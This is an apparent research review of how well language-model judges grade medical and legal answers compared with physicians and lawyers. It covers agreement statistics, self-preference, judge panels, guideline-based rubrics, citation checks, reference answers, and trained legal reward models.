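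All ten physicians graded the same 200 questions, and pairs of them had an average kappa of 0.61. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority verdict. For a fair comparison, Philipp and colleagues checked each physician against the majority of the other nine, and the average kappa was 0.71. Gemini therefore graded these short answers about as well as a typical physician on the panel. Six of the other judges scored between 0.54 and 0.62, and two small models with 4 billion weights scored 0.33 and 0.44.

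Graders could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Most of the ten physicians work in neurology, while the exam covers medicine broadly, so they had good reason to abstain sometimes.

Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most about 0.5% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, which agreed best with the physicians, never abstained. The other two, both small models, abstained on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers, but one of them abstained slightly less often on hard questions than on easy ones.

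A hospital might want a judge to handle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a doctor. With these instructions, the best judges would not have passed any answers to a doctor, including those they graded wrongly. Prompting for a confidence level might work better, since the phrase "lacking expertise" may not make a model account for uncertainty about a particular verdict. Abstaining more often would help only if the judge abstained on the answers it was likely to grade wrongly, which Philipp and colleagues did not test.

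### Do judges favor their own models?

A judge may rate its own model's answers highly because their style is familiar, or because it makes the same mistake that led to a wrong answer. It may also give high scores to every model, which is not self-preference.

Afrasyab tried to separate judges' general leniency from any preference for their own answers by having four models grade answers from all four. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. Adjusting for GPT-5.5's leniency toward the other models reduced the 16-point gap to about 11 points.

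That result could be chance for GPT-5.5 alone, but the four judges together also showed signs of self-preference. Of the 24 ways to match the four judges with the four models, the true matching gave the strongest sign of it. The effect was large enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the second-lowest rate of overconfident replies when it graded itself (14%), but the third-lowest when the other companies' judges graded it (30%).

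In the German study, four of five judges rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4 points less favorably. Five of six comparisons between related models also showed favoritism. Philipp and colleagues compared verdicts on the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain these gaps. But they didn't adjust for each judge's general leniency, so the true effects may be smaller.

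Human graders may have a similar bias. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five judge models scored about 3,000 answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Other clinicians had written some of the answers, and AI models had written the rest. The clinicians had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher score when a fellow clinician had written the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1.66 times the odds of giving a higher score to answers from its own model family, while MedGemma, a medical model from Google, tended to score its own family lower. The clinicians' preference may be partly justified if human answers fit local practice better.

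Self-preference isn't universal. The PrecepTron study found no systematic sign of it in GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. Still, a ranking that depends on a model grading itself is hard to trust, and it is easy to choose a judge from a different company than the models being compared.

### When a panel of judges helps

Combining judges from several companies should reduce self-preference, but it often did little to improve agreement with doctors. In the point-of-care study, the combined judges matched the physicians' ranking less well than Gemini or Claude did alone. In the German study, the best panel had a kappa of 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that comparison favored the panel, because Philipp and colleagues chose it from all the possible combinations using the same 200 questions.

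In the Rwanda study, Williams and colleagues counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale. The best single judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on four of eleven criteria. A panel weighted to fit the clinicians' scores met it on five criteria, but a panel that weighted all five judges equally met it on only one.

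These judges often made the same mistakes, which a panel can't cancel out. The judges in Rwanda had an average kappa of 0.53 with one another but only 0.22 with the clinicians, who averaged 0.32 among themselves. In Afrasyab's sample, all four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, including eight that the stricter clinician rejected, so no voting rule could have caught those eight.

Requiring a unanimous vote, instead of passing any reply that two judges approved, halved the lenient errors against the stricter clinician from 16 to 8 but raised the strict errors against the more lenient clinician from 3 to 9. The unanimous rule mostly made the panel stricter, and a developer could also get stricter verdicts by choosing a stricter judge. Grok alone agreed with the stricter clinician about as well as the unanimous panel did (kappa of 0.55 versus 0.56).

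A panel can help more when the task is to find a fact in a text. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten judges checked whether summaries of patient records contained specific facts. Their combined verdict had a kappa of 0.81 with the majority of seven physicians, higher than any judge alone or a single physician (0.67). Combining verdicts can correct one judge's misreading of a sentence, but not an idea of how cautious a doctor should be that all the judges share.

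### Which criteria produce the gap

Larger groups of physicians also disagree with judge models. *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from more than 400 physicians at several centers. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that these ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. The size of the gap seems to depend heavily on what the graders are asked to assess.

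Judges and experts disagree least about facts, at least when the judge has clear categories or something to check against. The German flashcards and the patient summaries are examples. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* also reports a kappa of 0.85 between its judge and physicians on answers to patients' questions about surgery. Both rated the answers using the same four categories, and the judge was neither more nor less favorable than the physicians overall. Accuracy can be harder to judge without clear categories or a reference. In the point-of-care study, it was one of the dimensions on which GPT-5.5 most favored its own answers.

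Agreement between judges and experts on completeness depends on how the question is asked. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with a senior eye specialist on answers to patients' questions. Their kappa was 0.79 for accuracy but only 0.44 for completeness, lower than the 0.57 between the specialist and a trainee. In the point-of-care study, however, judges agreed with physicians more on completeness than on any other criterion, probably because they only had to pick the more complete of two answers, and both judges and physicians tended to pick the longer one. Deciding whether a single answer is complete enough requires knowing what a patient needs to hear.

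Safety and uncertainty are even harder for judge models to score as experts do. Bokov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B as a judge to score AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3 on several criteria. They searched automatically for instructions that brought each score closer to those of six physicians. On new cases, this reduced the average error from 1.22 to 0.63 points for factual grounding and from 0.89 to 0.50 for the treatment plan, but the error for safety stayed at about 1 point.

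The error stayed at 1.67 for the final conclusion, a criterion that includes whether the answer is suitably uncertain. A judge that always gave 1.5 would be off by at most 1.5, although the published errors may also include penalties for missing scores. These figures are only suggestive because Bokov and colleagues had a limited sample of physician ratings.

*Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, lists empathy and harm among the subtle categories on which human graders disagree. In the eye study, however, the judge and the specialist had a kappa of 0.79 for empathy, as high as for accuracy. A subjective criterion can still be easy to grade if its signs are visible in the wording.

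The judges most consistently fail to penalize things that an answer should not contain. In Rwanda, every judge except GPT-5 was too lenient about irrelevant content, but the judges were not as lenient about missing information. Some also rewarded length far more than the clinicians did. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose 3.4-fold with Gemini and 2.6-fold with Claude, compared with 1.2-fold with the clinicians. The judges gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, although the clinicians found bias in some. Overconfidence when information is missing is a similar problem, because the answer makes a firm claim that it should have left out.

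This pattern may also help explain why related models can look strict in one study and lenient in another. GPT-5.1 was too strict on ClinConsensus, where the criteria mostly require specific content, while GPT-5.5 was the most lenient of Afrasyab's judges on a criterion that requires restraint. But the pattern can't be the whole explanation, because models also differ in their general strictness. In Rwanda, GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight of eleven criteria, and Gemini was more lenient than they were on eight. Correcting a judge's leniency on one criterion may therefore not work on another.

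The judges in the Rwandan study had a simple prompt, with no Rwandan guidelines or information about local diseases, both of which the clinicians would have known. Williams and colleagues suggest that adding these, along with worked examples for the subjective criteria, might narrow the gap between judges and clinicians. The most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician.

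## Guidelines, citations and reference answers in medical grading

Williams and colleagues suggested giving judge models local guidelines to grade with. Other researchers propose basing the grading criteria themselves on published guidelines.

### Physicians' opinions or published guidelines

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, criticize HealthBench for relying on the opinions of the physicians who wrote its criteria. Evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion below clinical trials and systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. A rubric based on opinion can turn the habits of one doctor or region into a general standard, and a model trained on its scores will learn those habits. Mutisya and colleagues are especially concerned about Africa, because HealthBench has few questions on neglected tropical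 diseases and its criteria may conflict with local guidelines.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes linking each grading criterion to a guideline in a version-controlled collection, so that anyone can see which edition it came from and update it when the guideline changes. Criteria backed by stronger evidence would count for more, as rated by GRADE, a standard system for judging how certain medical evidence is. Override rules would allow for cases where the guideline doesn't fit. The proposal drew on Kenyan, South African and WHO guidelines, but the researchers ran no evaluation.

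Others have since built parts of it. *GAPS* (2025) generates rubrics automatically from guidelines and uses GRADE to rank the evidence. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) draws on about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. For each criterion that makes a medical claim, it records the source's issuer, year, version, region and exact wording. A region label could have flagged the Brazilian emergency numbers that caused trouble when Hisada and colleagues tested HealthBench questions in Japan.

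Another argument for an outside standard is that agreement with physicians doesn't show who is right. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. The verdicts are consistent with GPT-4.1 being right 66% of the time and the physicians 88%, but also with GPT-4.1 always being right and the physicians 78.5%. Both are extremes, and the first requires GPT-4.1 to be wrong whenever at least one physician disagreed with it. But only evidence from outside the panel, such as a guideline, could narrow the range.

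The two kinds of rubric may not differ much in content. Kaul and Khurshid found that about 86% of HealthBench Professional's criteria on clinical facts or decisions match a passage in a guideline or similar document. Linking those criteria to their sources would make them easier to check and update but would change few grades. A criterion that matches one country's guideline can still contradict another's.

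### Where guidelines fall short

Guidelines change quickly and differ between countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from *BMJ Best Practice*, which summarizes guidelines and evidence for doctors. Of its 354 US topics, 140 changed in clinically important ways between December 2025 and September 2026. The researchers also compared the US and international editions on 82 topics and wrote 731 pairs of cases in which the recommended care depends on the region.

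Giving a model the wrong guideline can be worse than giving it none. When the researchers gave seven Gemini models either an outdated edition or one for the wrong region, the models' answers followed the correct guidance less often than when they had no text. These models were answering questions, not grading them, but a judge that relied as heavily on an outdated guideline would mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

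The benchmark's judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rates each treatment plan against criteria taken from the *BMJ* text, on a four-level scale from acceptable to a major deviation. It gave the same rating as physicians on 178 of 200 AI-written plans, but Bergamaschi and colleagues had adjusted its prompt using those same plans. Most of the plans were probably acceptable, so a judge that rated every plan acceptable would also have agreed with physicians often. On the main benchmark, the judge found major deviations in fewer than 1% of the models' plans, so the 200 plans probably included too few major deviations to show whether it can catch dangerous advice.

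When nine primary care physicians wrote plans for the same 200 cases, the judge rated only 50.5% of the plans acceptable, though it found major deviations in just 2%. More than half of the cases involved hospital or specialist care, and the physicians wrote short notes that left out steps that the guidelines include. The researchers had calibrated the judge on AI-written plans, so it may grade physicians' short notes too strictly.

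Some patients don't fit any guideline. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs who often missed her pills. Her physician realized that diltiazem was causing the swelling and that furosemide, which she took to treat it, was lowering her potassium. The physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and successfully treated both her heart condition and the swelling. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide and two additional drugs, in an answer it described as guideline-directed. A rubric written from heart failure guidelines could easily have given that answer a higher score than the physician's.

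An official text can also mislead a judge directly. In a published case, a woman's pancreatitis cleared up after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a multiple-choice question about her and had Gemini check possible answers against the drug's US label, which covers only approved uses. Gemini accepted "ineffective" as correct. With the case report attached, it chose "effective, with low certainty" for her, but still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. One recovery is only weak evidence that the drug works, but Gemini had treated the absence of pancreatitis from the label as evidence that it doesn't.

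Recording each guideline's version and region can deal with outdated and foreign guidelines, but it doesn't help when a guideline doesn't cover a patient's situation. Mutisya and colleagues propose override rules for such cases. Someone still has to decide when to apply them, so guideline-based grading still depends partly on physicians' opinions.

### Can judges tell whether an answer is verifiable?

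A judge may also have to assess an answer's sources. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tested this with 36 scenarios about neuromuscular diseases that are easy to confuse. GPT-4.1 answered each scenario in three ways, for a total of 108 answers: from memory, with guidelines and abstracts as plain text, and with the researchers' own knowledge graph, a database that links each fact to a numbered paper in the PubMed index.

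Three judge models, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on verifiability and four other qualities. They graded first blind, then again with an audit showing which cited papers existed, their titles and whether they were relevant. Three neurologists also graded answers from two of the three versions. The table gives the average verifiability scores, with the range across the neurologists.

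| Graders | From memory | With plain text | With knowledge graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges, blind | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Judges, with audit | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |
| Neurologists | 2.35–3.03 | – | 3.69–4.00 |

The judges could not assess verifiability without outside help. Their blind scores barely separated the three versions, and their agreement with one another was slightly worse than chance (Krippendorff's alpha of −0.09). With the audit, alpha rose to 0.89.

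Ahmed and colleagues conclude that judges can't detect fabricated citations without such a check, but this experiment mostly shows a more basic failure, which is that the judges gave high marks to answers with almost nothing to verify. GPT-4.1's 36 answers from memory cited only two PubMed papers, both irrelevant, and the plain-text version had no verifiable citations. Clearer instructions might have fixed the scoring, for example by telling the judges to count the claims with a PubMed number.

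Instructions alone would not be enough for a judge to grade answers with plausible but wrong citations, because it can't tell which citations are wrong without looking them up. When told to cite a paper for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different PubMed numbers. About 15% belonged to relevant papers, 79% to real papers in unrelated fields, and 6% to no paper.

The audit did not make the judges grade like the neurologists, either. Audited judges scored the memory and knowledge-graph versions 3.3 points apart, while the neurologists' gaps ranged from 0.7 to 1.7. On the 72 answers that people also graded, the correlation between the judges' and clinicians' verifiability scores was 0.30 without the audit and 0.25 with it. The audited judges' correlation with two senior neurologists was higher, at 0.73 on 46 or 47 scores. The larger comparison included a trainee who took marks off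 for citing papers to support common knowledge. An audited judge seems good at detecting whether checkable citations are present, but clinicians also consider whether a claim needs one.

A relevant citation may still fail to support the claim. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims from the knowledge-graph answers with the abstracts they cited. The abstracts directly supported 53% of the claims, contradicted two, and covered the same topic as the rest without stating them. The 99% agreement they report counts every claim that wasn't contradicted. GPT-4.1 had also written the claims it was checking.

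### Do better citations go with better answers?

If well-cited answers were more accurate, a citation check could replace some of the grading against physicians' criteria. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, looked for this link in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench and got 3,474 usable overviews. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews on 41,180 of the physicians' criteria, without seeing the cited pages. A separate classifier checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews' statements.

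The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements attributed to them, after correction for the classifier's errors. An overview's share of supported statements had almost no correlation with its score for accuracy and completeness (0.01). Source quality also had little relation to the score, which rose slightly with ratings on one checklist of website credibility (0.10) and fell slightly with ratings on another (−0.05). The 320 overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the others (39.2%).

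Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may answer mostly from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and look for citations afterward. A simpler explanation is how the rubrics work. About 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for omissions, and a better citation for a statement already in the overview can't recover those points.

The study may also have missed a modest link. The classifier could check only about four statements per overview with citations, and it disagreed with human coders on 19% of a sample. The support figure for any one overview is therefore very rough, and this noise pushes the correlation toward zero. On shorter questions the correlation was still only 0.06. The comparison with uncited overviews is also uneven, because Google more often left out citations on high-risk questions, which tended to score higher for other reasons.

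Even so, the results don't support using citation checks instead of grading accuracy, since a true statement may have a bad citation and a well-supported one may omit the warning a patient needs.

The same study suggests that judges find errors more easily when a criterion names them. GPT-4.1 judged that 93% of overviews met a general criterion of containing no factually incorrect information. Some rubrics also named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, and GPT-4.1 found such a claim in 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. Some of those claims may have been harmful without being false. Still, a hospital that asks a judge only whether an answer is "accurate" will probably miss many errors.

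### Questions and grading from government guidance

The UK Health Security Agency built PubHealthBench, a benchmark in which both the questions and the grading come from official text (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025, *Healthy LLMs?*). The researchers divided government guidance into short sections and kept those that contained a public health recommendation. Llama-3.3-70B wrote two multiple-choice questions for each section, and another automated step removed questions with likely errors. The researchers also dropped questions based on withdrawn guidance. This left 8,090 questions from 687 documents.

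Experts checked 800 questions and found about 5.5% ambiguous or invalid, mostly because one of the options marked wrong was as good as the official answer. Guidance often changes, and about 31% of the questions came from documents at least partly updated during 2024. The agency can rerun the process when guidance changes.

For 760 of the questions, models also had to answer in their own words. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the official answer and six related passages from the guidance, and decided whether the response was consistent with them. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, scored 74%, compared with about 92% on the multiple-choice version. GPT-4o-mini scored only 43% when it answered without the passages, so as a judge it must have relied heavily on the text it was given. A major advantage of supplying evidence is that a cheap model can grade answers to questions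 it couldn't answer itself.

Harris and colleagues found similar results with three other judges, but judges can agree with one another and still differ from experts. One risk is that the judge is too strict. It was asked to check whether responses were consistent with UK guidance. Most failed responses omitted or contradicted that guidance, but some added recommendations that were not in it, which can still be medically sound.

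### How a single reference answer makes a judge strict

A small check by Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025) in *ECG-LLM* shows this kind of error. They trained models on literature about electrocardiograms, or heart tracings, and tested them on question-answer pairs another model had written from the same literature. The judge, DeepSeek R1, decided whether the trained models' answers were correct, using the passage each question came from. A cardiology expert then reviewed 20 of its verdicts.

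| Judge's verdict | Expert: correct | Expert: partially correct | Expert: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Incorrect | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The expert confirmed all 13 answers that the judge had passed, but considered three of the seven failed answers correct and a fourth partially correct. The judge therefore erred only by being too strict. With so few answers, the error rates are very uncertain. Even if one in five of the answers the judge passes were wrong, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no such error among 13.

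One would expect this pattern from a judge that relies on one source. Suppose the question is what a prolonged QT interval on a heart tracing means, and the reference answer is that it raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. Another answer might correctly say that the heart muscle is taking too long to recover between beats, but a judge that looks for the reference answer will fail it. An answer that matches a correct reference is nearly always right, but one that differs from it may be right too.

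Strict errors make up a larger share of the failures as the answering models improve. In the table, the judge failed 3 of the 16 correct answers, or about a fifth. Suppose it always fails a fifth of correct answers and never passes a wrong one. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, the judge fails 44% of its answers, and about a third of those are correct. If the model answers 90% correctly, the judge fails 28%, giving it a score of 72%, and nearly two thirds of the failed answers are correct.

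The errors may also favor some models over others. Ahrens and colleagues trained their models on questions and answers produced in the same way as the test, so those models' answers were closer in wording to the reference answers than Claude Sonnet 3.7's were. The researchers acknowledge that style may have influenced the judge. Claude still came first, but a strict judge could have understated its lead.

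A reference answer works better when correct answers vary little, as with the single missing words on the German flashcards. For open questions, the grading instructions can allow alternatives. For example, the scale that Bergamaschi and colleagues used gives full marks for an equivalent drug from the same class. An expert could also review only the answers that the judge fails. In the ECG check, this would have meant reading 7 answers instead of 20 and would have caught every error. This works only while the reference is correct, because a judge with an outdated reference will pass outdated answers that the expert will never see.

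## Whether training a judge on legal data helps

A single text, such as the article of a statute that sets a fine, often settles the right answer to a legal question. Developers can therefore try to improve a legal judge model by giving it a reference answer based on that text, or they can train it on legal examples. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese, and a judge model has to pick the better answer in each pair.

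### Making the pairs

About 30 models answered the questions, and legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, based partly on its reference answer. For most tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers from 0 to 100. Two kinds of task used fixed rules instead. Answers that recited a statute were scored on how much of their wording matched the official text, and answers that predicted a prison sentence lost one point for each month of difference from the reference sentence. For a man who had run an unlicensed clinic, the reference sentence was 16 months, so an answer of 18 months scored higher than one of 30.

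The researchers paired answers whose scores were at least 10% apart. Five master's students in law compared the answers using the rubrics, and the researchers kept a pair only if the student preferred the answer with the higher automatic score. They also measured agreement in a separate double-blind check. Ties count as disagreements in the table.

| Level | Example task | Pairs | Two annotators agreed | Annotator agreed with automatic preference |
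| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Reciting a statute | 306 | 76% | 82% |
| Understanding | Building a timeline of a case | 228 | 70% | 74% |
| Analysis | Identifying the disputed issues | 377 | 65% | 78% |
| Decision | Predicting a sentence | 296 | 76% | 82% |
| Writing | Drafting an indictment | 124 | 96% | 90% |
| All | | 1,331 | 79% | 80% |

The figures for single levels are rough because the check covered only 5% of the pairs. The high agreement on writing is also less meaningful because the guidelines for those tasks allowed annotators to read Gemini's reasons for its scores, which would tend to bring their judgments closer to Gemini's and to one another's.

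### Large general models and small trained ones

| Judge | Kind | Correct choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General model, prompted | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | General model, prompted | 83.66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model, prompted | 82.95% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Reward model trained on general preferences | 78.25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model trained on general preferences | 78.14% |
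| Qwen3-8B | General model, prompted | 75.69% |
| LegalOne-8B | Model trained for legal tasks, prompted | 74.68% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models make better legal judges than fine-tuned reward models. But their comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size, since none of the fine-tuned judges has more than about 8 billion weights. The two best are built on Qwen3-8B, and both chose correctly about 2.5 percentage points more often than Qwen3-8B did with a prompt alone. This gain is small, given a margin of error of about two points on each figure, but it gives no reason to think that fine-tuning made them worse. A large general model is probably the better choice for a law firm that can send its documents to an outside company, but the results slightly favor a trained judge for a firm that has to run a small model on its own machines.

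LegalOne-8B was trained to answer legal questions rather than to grade answers. It scored higher than Qwen3-8B on knowledge (83.5% versus 76.5%) but much lower on writing (54.8% versus 70.6%), barely above the 50% expected from guessing. More legal knowledge seems to help a judge spot a wrong article but not compare two long documents.

### What the filter removes

Claude's 86.85% probably overstates how often it would agree with legally trained people on legal answers in general. The student annotators agreed with the automatic preference on 80% of pairs, or 86% excluding ties, so they called about 7% of pairs ties and preferred the other answer in about 13%. If these rates describe the pairs before filtering, the filter removed about one in five, including every pair on which a student disagreed with the automatic preference.

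If a judge were right on 87% of the remaining pairs but only half of those where the student preferred the other answer, its accuracy across both groups would be about 82%. If it shared many of Gemini's mistakes and got only 30% of the second group right, its overall accuracy would be about 79%.

The filter may therefore favor judges that grade as Gemini does, because it removes the pairs on which Gemini's standards differed from the student's. It did not obviously favor Google's own models, since Gemini 3 Flash came fourth and Claude Opus 4.7, which had written none of the answers, came first. But large general models may share many of Gemini's standards, and the filter would then widen their lead over small trained judges. Huang and colleagues could check this by running the judges on the discarded pairs, with the students' choices as labels.

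They checked for self-preference and found that judges picked their own answers less often than the labels did. This is weak evidence against self-preference. Suppose the labels favor a strong model's answer in 80% of the pairs that include one, and the same model, as judge, makes random mistakes on 15% of pairs. It will pick its own answer only 71% of the time, even if it has no bias against itself. Random mistakes could also hide a moderate self-preference.

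A second test suggests that the benchmark measures something useful. Ten judges each chose the best of four answers that a small model had written to questions from two other Chinese legal benchmarks. The judges ranked almost the same on this task as on LegalRewardBench (a Spearman correlation of 0.98). Claude Opus 4.5's choices raised the small model's score from 51.0 to 54.3, while the weakest judge's choices scored no better than a single answer. The test used only 50 questions from each benchmark, and one of the two had supplied 182 of LegalRewardBench's pairs.

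### Training on legal pairs

Huang and colleagues then trained their own legal judges on about 39,000 pairs of answers. About 33,000 pairs came from exam questions and 6,000 from LegalDelta, a data set for training models in legal reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each question against the reference answer, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair.

They tried two designs. A scoring judge reads one answer at a time and returns a number r. Training adjusts the numbers so that they predict which answer in a pair is better, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

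P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. In the other design, the judge reads both answers and writes a comparison, and it is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct choices.

| Judge | Based on Qwen3-8B | Based on Qwen2.5-7B |
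| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Scoring judge, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Scoring judge, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Writing judge, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Writing judge, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| No training, but given the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Huang and colleagues describe the gains from training as limited and inconsistent, and recommend prompting a strong general model instead. The results for Qwen3-8B fit this view, since it improved by 3.3 points at best and got worse as a scoring judge. The view fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because training on just 6,000 pairs improved it by 7.3 points as a scoring judge, more than the 5.3 points it gained from the reference answer. With all 39,000 pairs, both scoring judges reached about 73%. That may be the limit of what models can learn from this data, in which case training raised the weaker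 model to that level and lowered the stronger one to it.

The data had clear weaknesses. GPT-5.2 supplied the labels, and about 85% of the pairs came from exam questions, although the benchmark also tests drafting and summarizing. PrecepTron, by contrast, improved on all five of its medical tasks with far fewer examples, but it was trained on physicians' scores and tested on the same rubrics. The legal trials are therefore weak evidence of what a judge could learn from lawyers' grades.

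The form of the pairs can also matter more than their legal content. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, with 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Models answered each question from a set of legal passages, and in half the cases the researchers had removed the passage with the answer, so the right response was to decline. Another model labeled the answers, and no lawyers checked the labels.

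The small model Ministral-8B picked the better response in 59.3% of these pairs before training. Training on the legal pairs raised this to 61.9%, while training on general pairs about staying within a given text raised it to 67.6%. The legal pairs may have helped little because refusals averaged about 11 tokens and full answers about 100, so the judge could learn to choose by length. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote the legal pairs to make the two responses similar in length, accuracy rose to 81.8%.

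That jump is hard to interpret because the test pairs had been rewritten in the same way as the training pairs, so the judge may partly have learned to recognize the rewriting. Better evidence comes from 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing statutes, which have known answers. Training on legal and general pairs together raised Ministral-8B's accuracy on these questions from 54.2% to 70.4%, mostly because it stopped answering "yes" to nearly all of them. Two Qwen models gained less than three points.

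### Separate scores for separate qualities

Training data that records only which of two answers is better doesn't show whether that answer was preferred for citing the right statute, reasoning more soundly or being better written. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a separate judge for each of three qualities. Legal experts helped define the qualities, partly by studying models' mistakes.

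Each judge started from Qwen3-8B and was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of answers ranked by score. For the "style" judge, rules scored answers by comparing them with real Chinese court judgments on features such as sentence length and legal vocabulary. For the "element" judge, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored whether answers covered the right parties, facts, statutes and decision. For the "chain" judge, answers were scored on the order, completeness, correctness and economy of their reasoning. Rules produced these scores where a task had fixed steps, and a model produced them otherwise.

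Cai and colleagues compared their judges with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the two best reward models on the Chinese LegalRewardBench. It has the same base model as their judges but was trained on general preferences, so this is the most direct comparison of legal and general training. The style row shows how often the judge preferred a real court text to a version written by a model. The other rows show the average quality of the answers the judge picked from sets of five.

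| Quality | Random choice | General reward model | Legal reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | 50.0 | 78.5 | 81.8 |
| Element | 49.6 | 68.0 | 66.3 |
| Chain | 45.4 | 50.2 | 50.5 |

Training the judge on legal data somewhat improved its assessment of style, made almost no difference to its assessment of reasoning, and left it slightly worse at picking answers with the right legal content. It achieved these results with much less training data than Skywork had. But recognizing the style of Chinese court writing is of limited help in checking whether legal advice is correct.

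The researchers also merged the three judges into one by adding together the changes training made to their weights. The merged judge did nearly as well on elements (65.8), but its score fell to 69.8 on style and to 46.8 on reasoning, which is little better than chance.

The legal judges looked more useful as reward models. Training a model with the element judge raised its average on five legal tasks, such as naming the charge and calculating sums of money, from 60.6 to 66.7. The chain judge added only 0.4 points, and a reward that checked only the final answer brought the average to 60.9. These tasks have known answers, so the scores don't depend on another judge's opinion. However, Cai and colleagues did not try Skywork as the reward model, so the element judge's gain may come from using a learned judge rather than from legal training. They also report no comparison between their judges'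 verdicts and lawyers' grades.

Muhakim, a judge for Turkish law, puts several qualities into one model. Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026), in *Mecellem Models*, describe how it scores an answer on citing statutes, legal accuracy, citing case law, clear language and depth. The overall score is

score = Σᵢ αᵢ(question) × rᵢ(answer)

Here rᵢ is the answer's score on quality i, and αᵢ is the weight of that quality for this kind of question. The five weights add up to 1. Suppose that for a question about a regulation, citing statutes has a weight of 0.5 and citing case law has a weight of 0.1. An extra point for statutes then raises the total five times as much as an extra point for case law. Varying the weights is sensible because fixed weights would penalize an answer for omitting precedents that the question doesn't call for.

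Muhakim first learned to assign the five scores from labeled answers, then learned how to weight them from pairs of answers, and finally went through a correction meant to stop it from favoring longer answers. Uğur and colleagues don't say who labeled the answers or give a figure for Muhakim's agreement with lawyers.

Their company, NewmindAI, used Muhakim to compare its own Turkish legal models with the Qwen models they were built from. Each model answered 116 questions, given the first 5 to 100 tokens of a reference text. With short extracts, the legal models' scores were often more than 100% higher. These percentages mean little because the original models' scores were near zero or negative, and even a small improvement on a score near zero is a large percentage. With 100 tokens, the original 4-billion-weight model scored slightly higher than the legal one, although the legal model's public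 description, *Mecellem-Qwen3-4B-TR*, claims consistent improvements at every length. Without lawyers' grades, these results can't show whether the legal models give better answers or just answers that Muhakim scores higher.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Huang and colleagues got more consistent gains by adding the reference answer to the prompt. The last column leaves out the decision level for a reason explained below.

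| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Gain in points | Gain outside the decision level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 91.81% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54% | 88.73% | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.65% | 83.43% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
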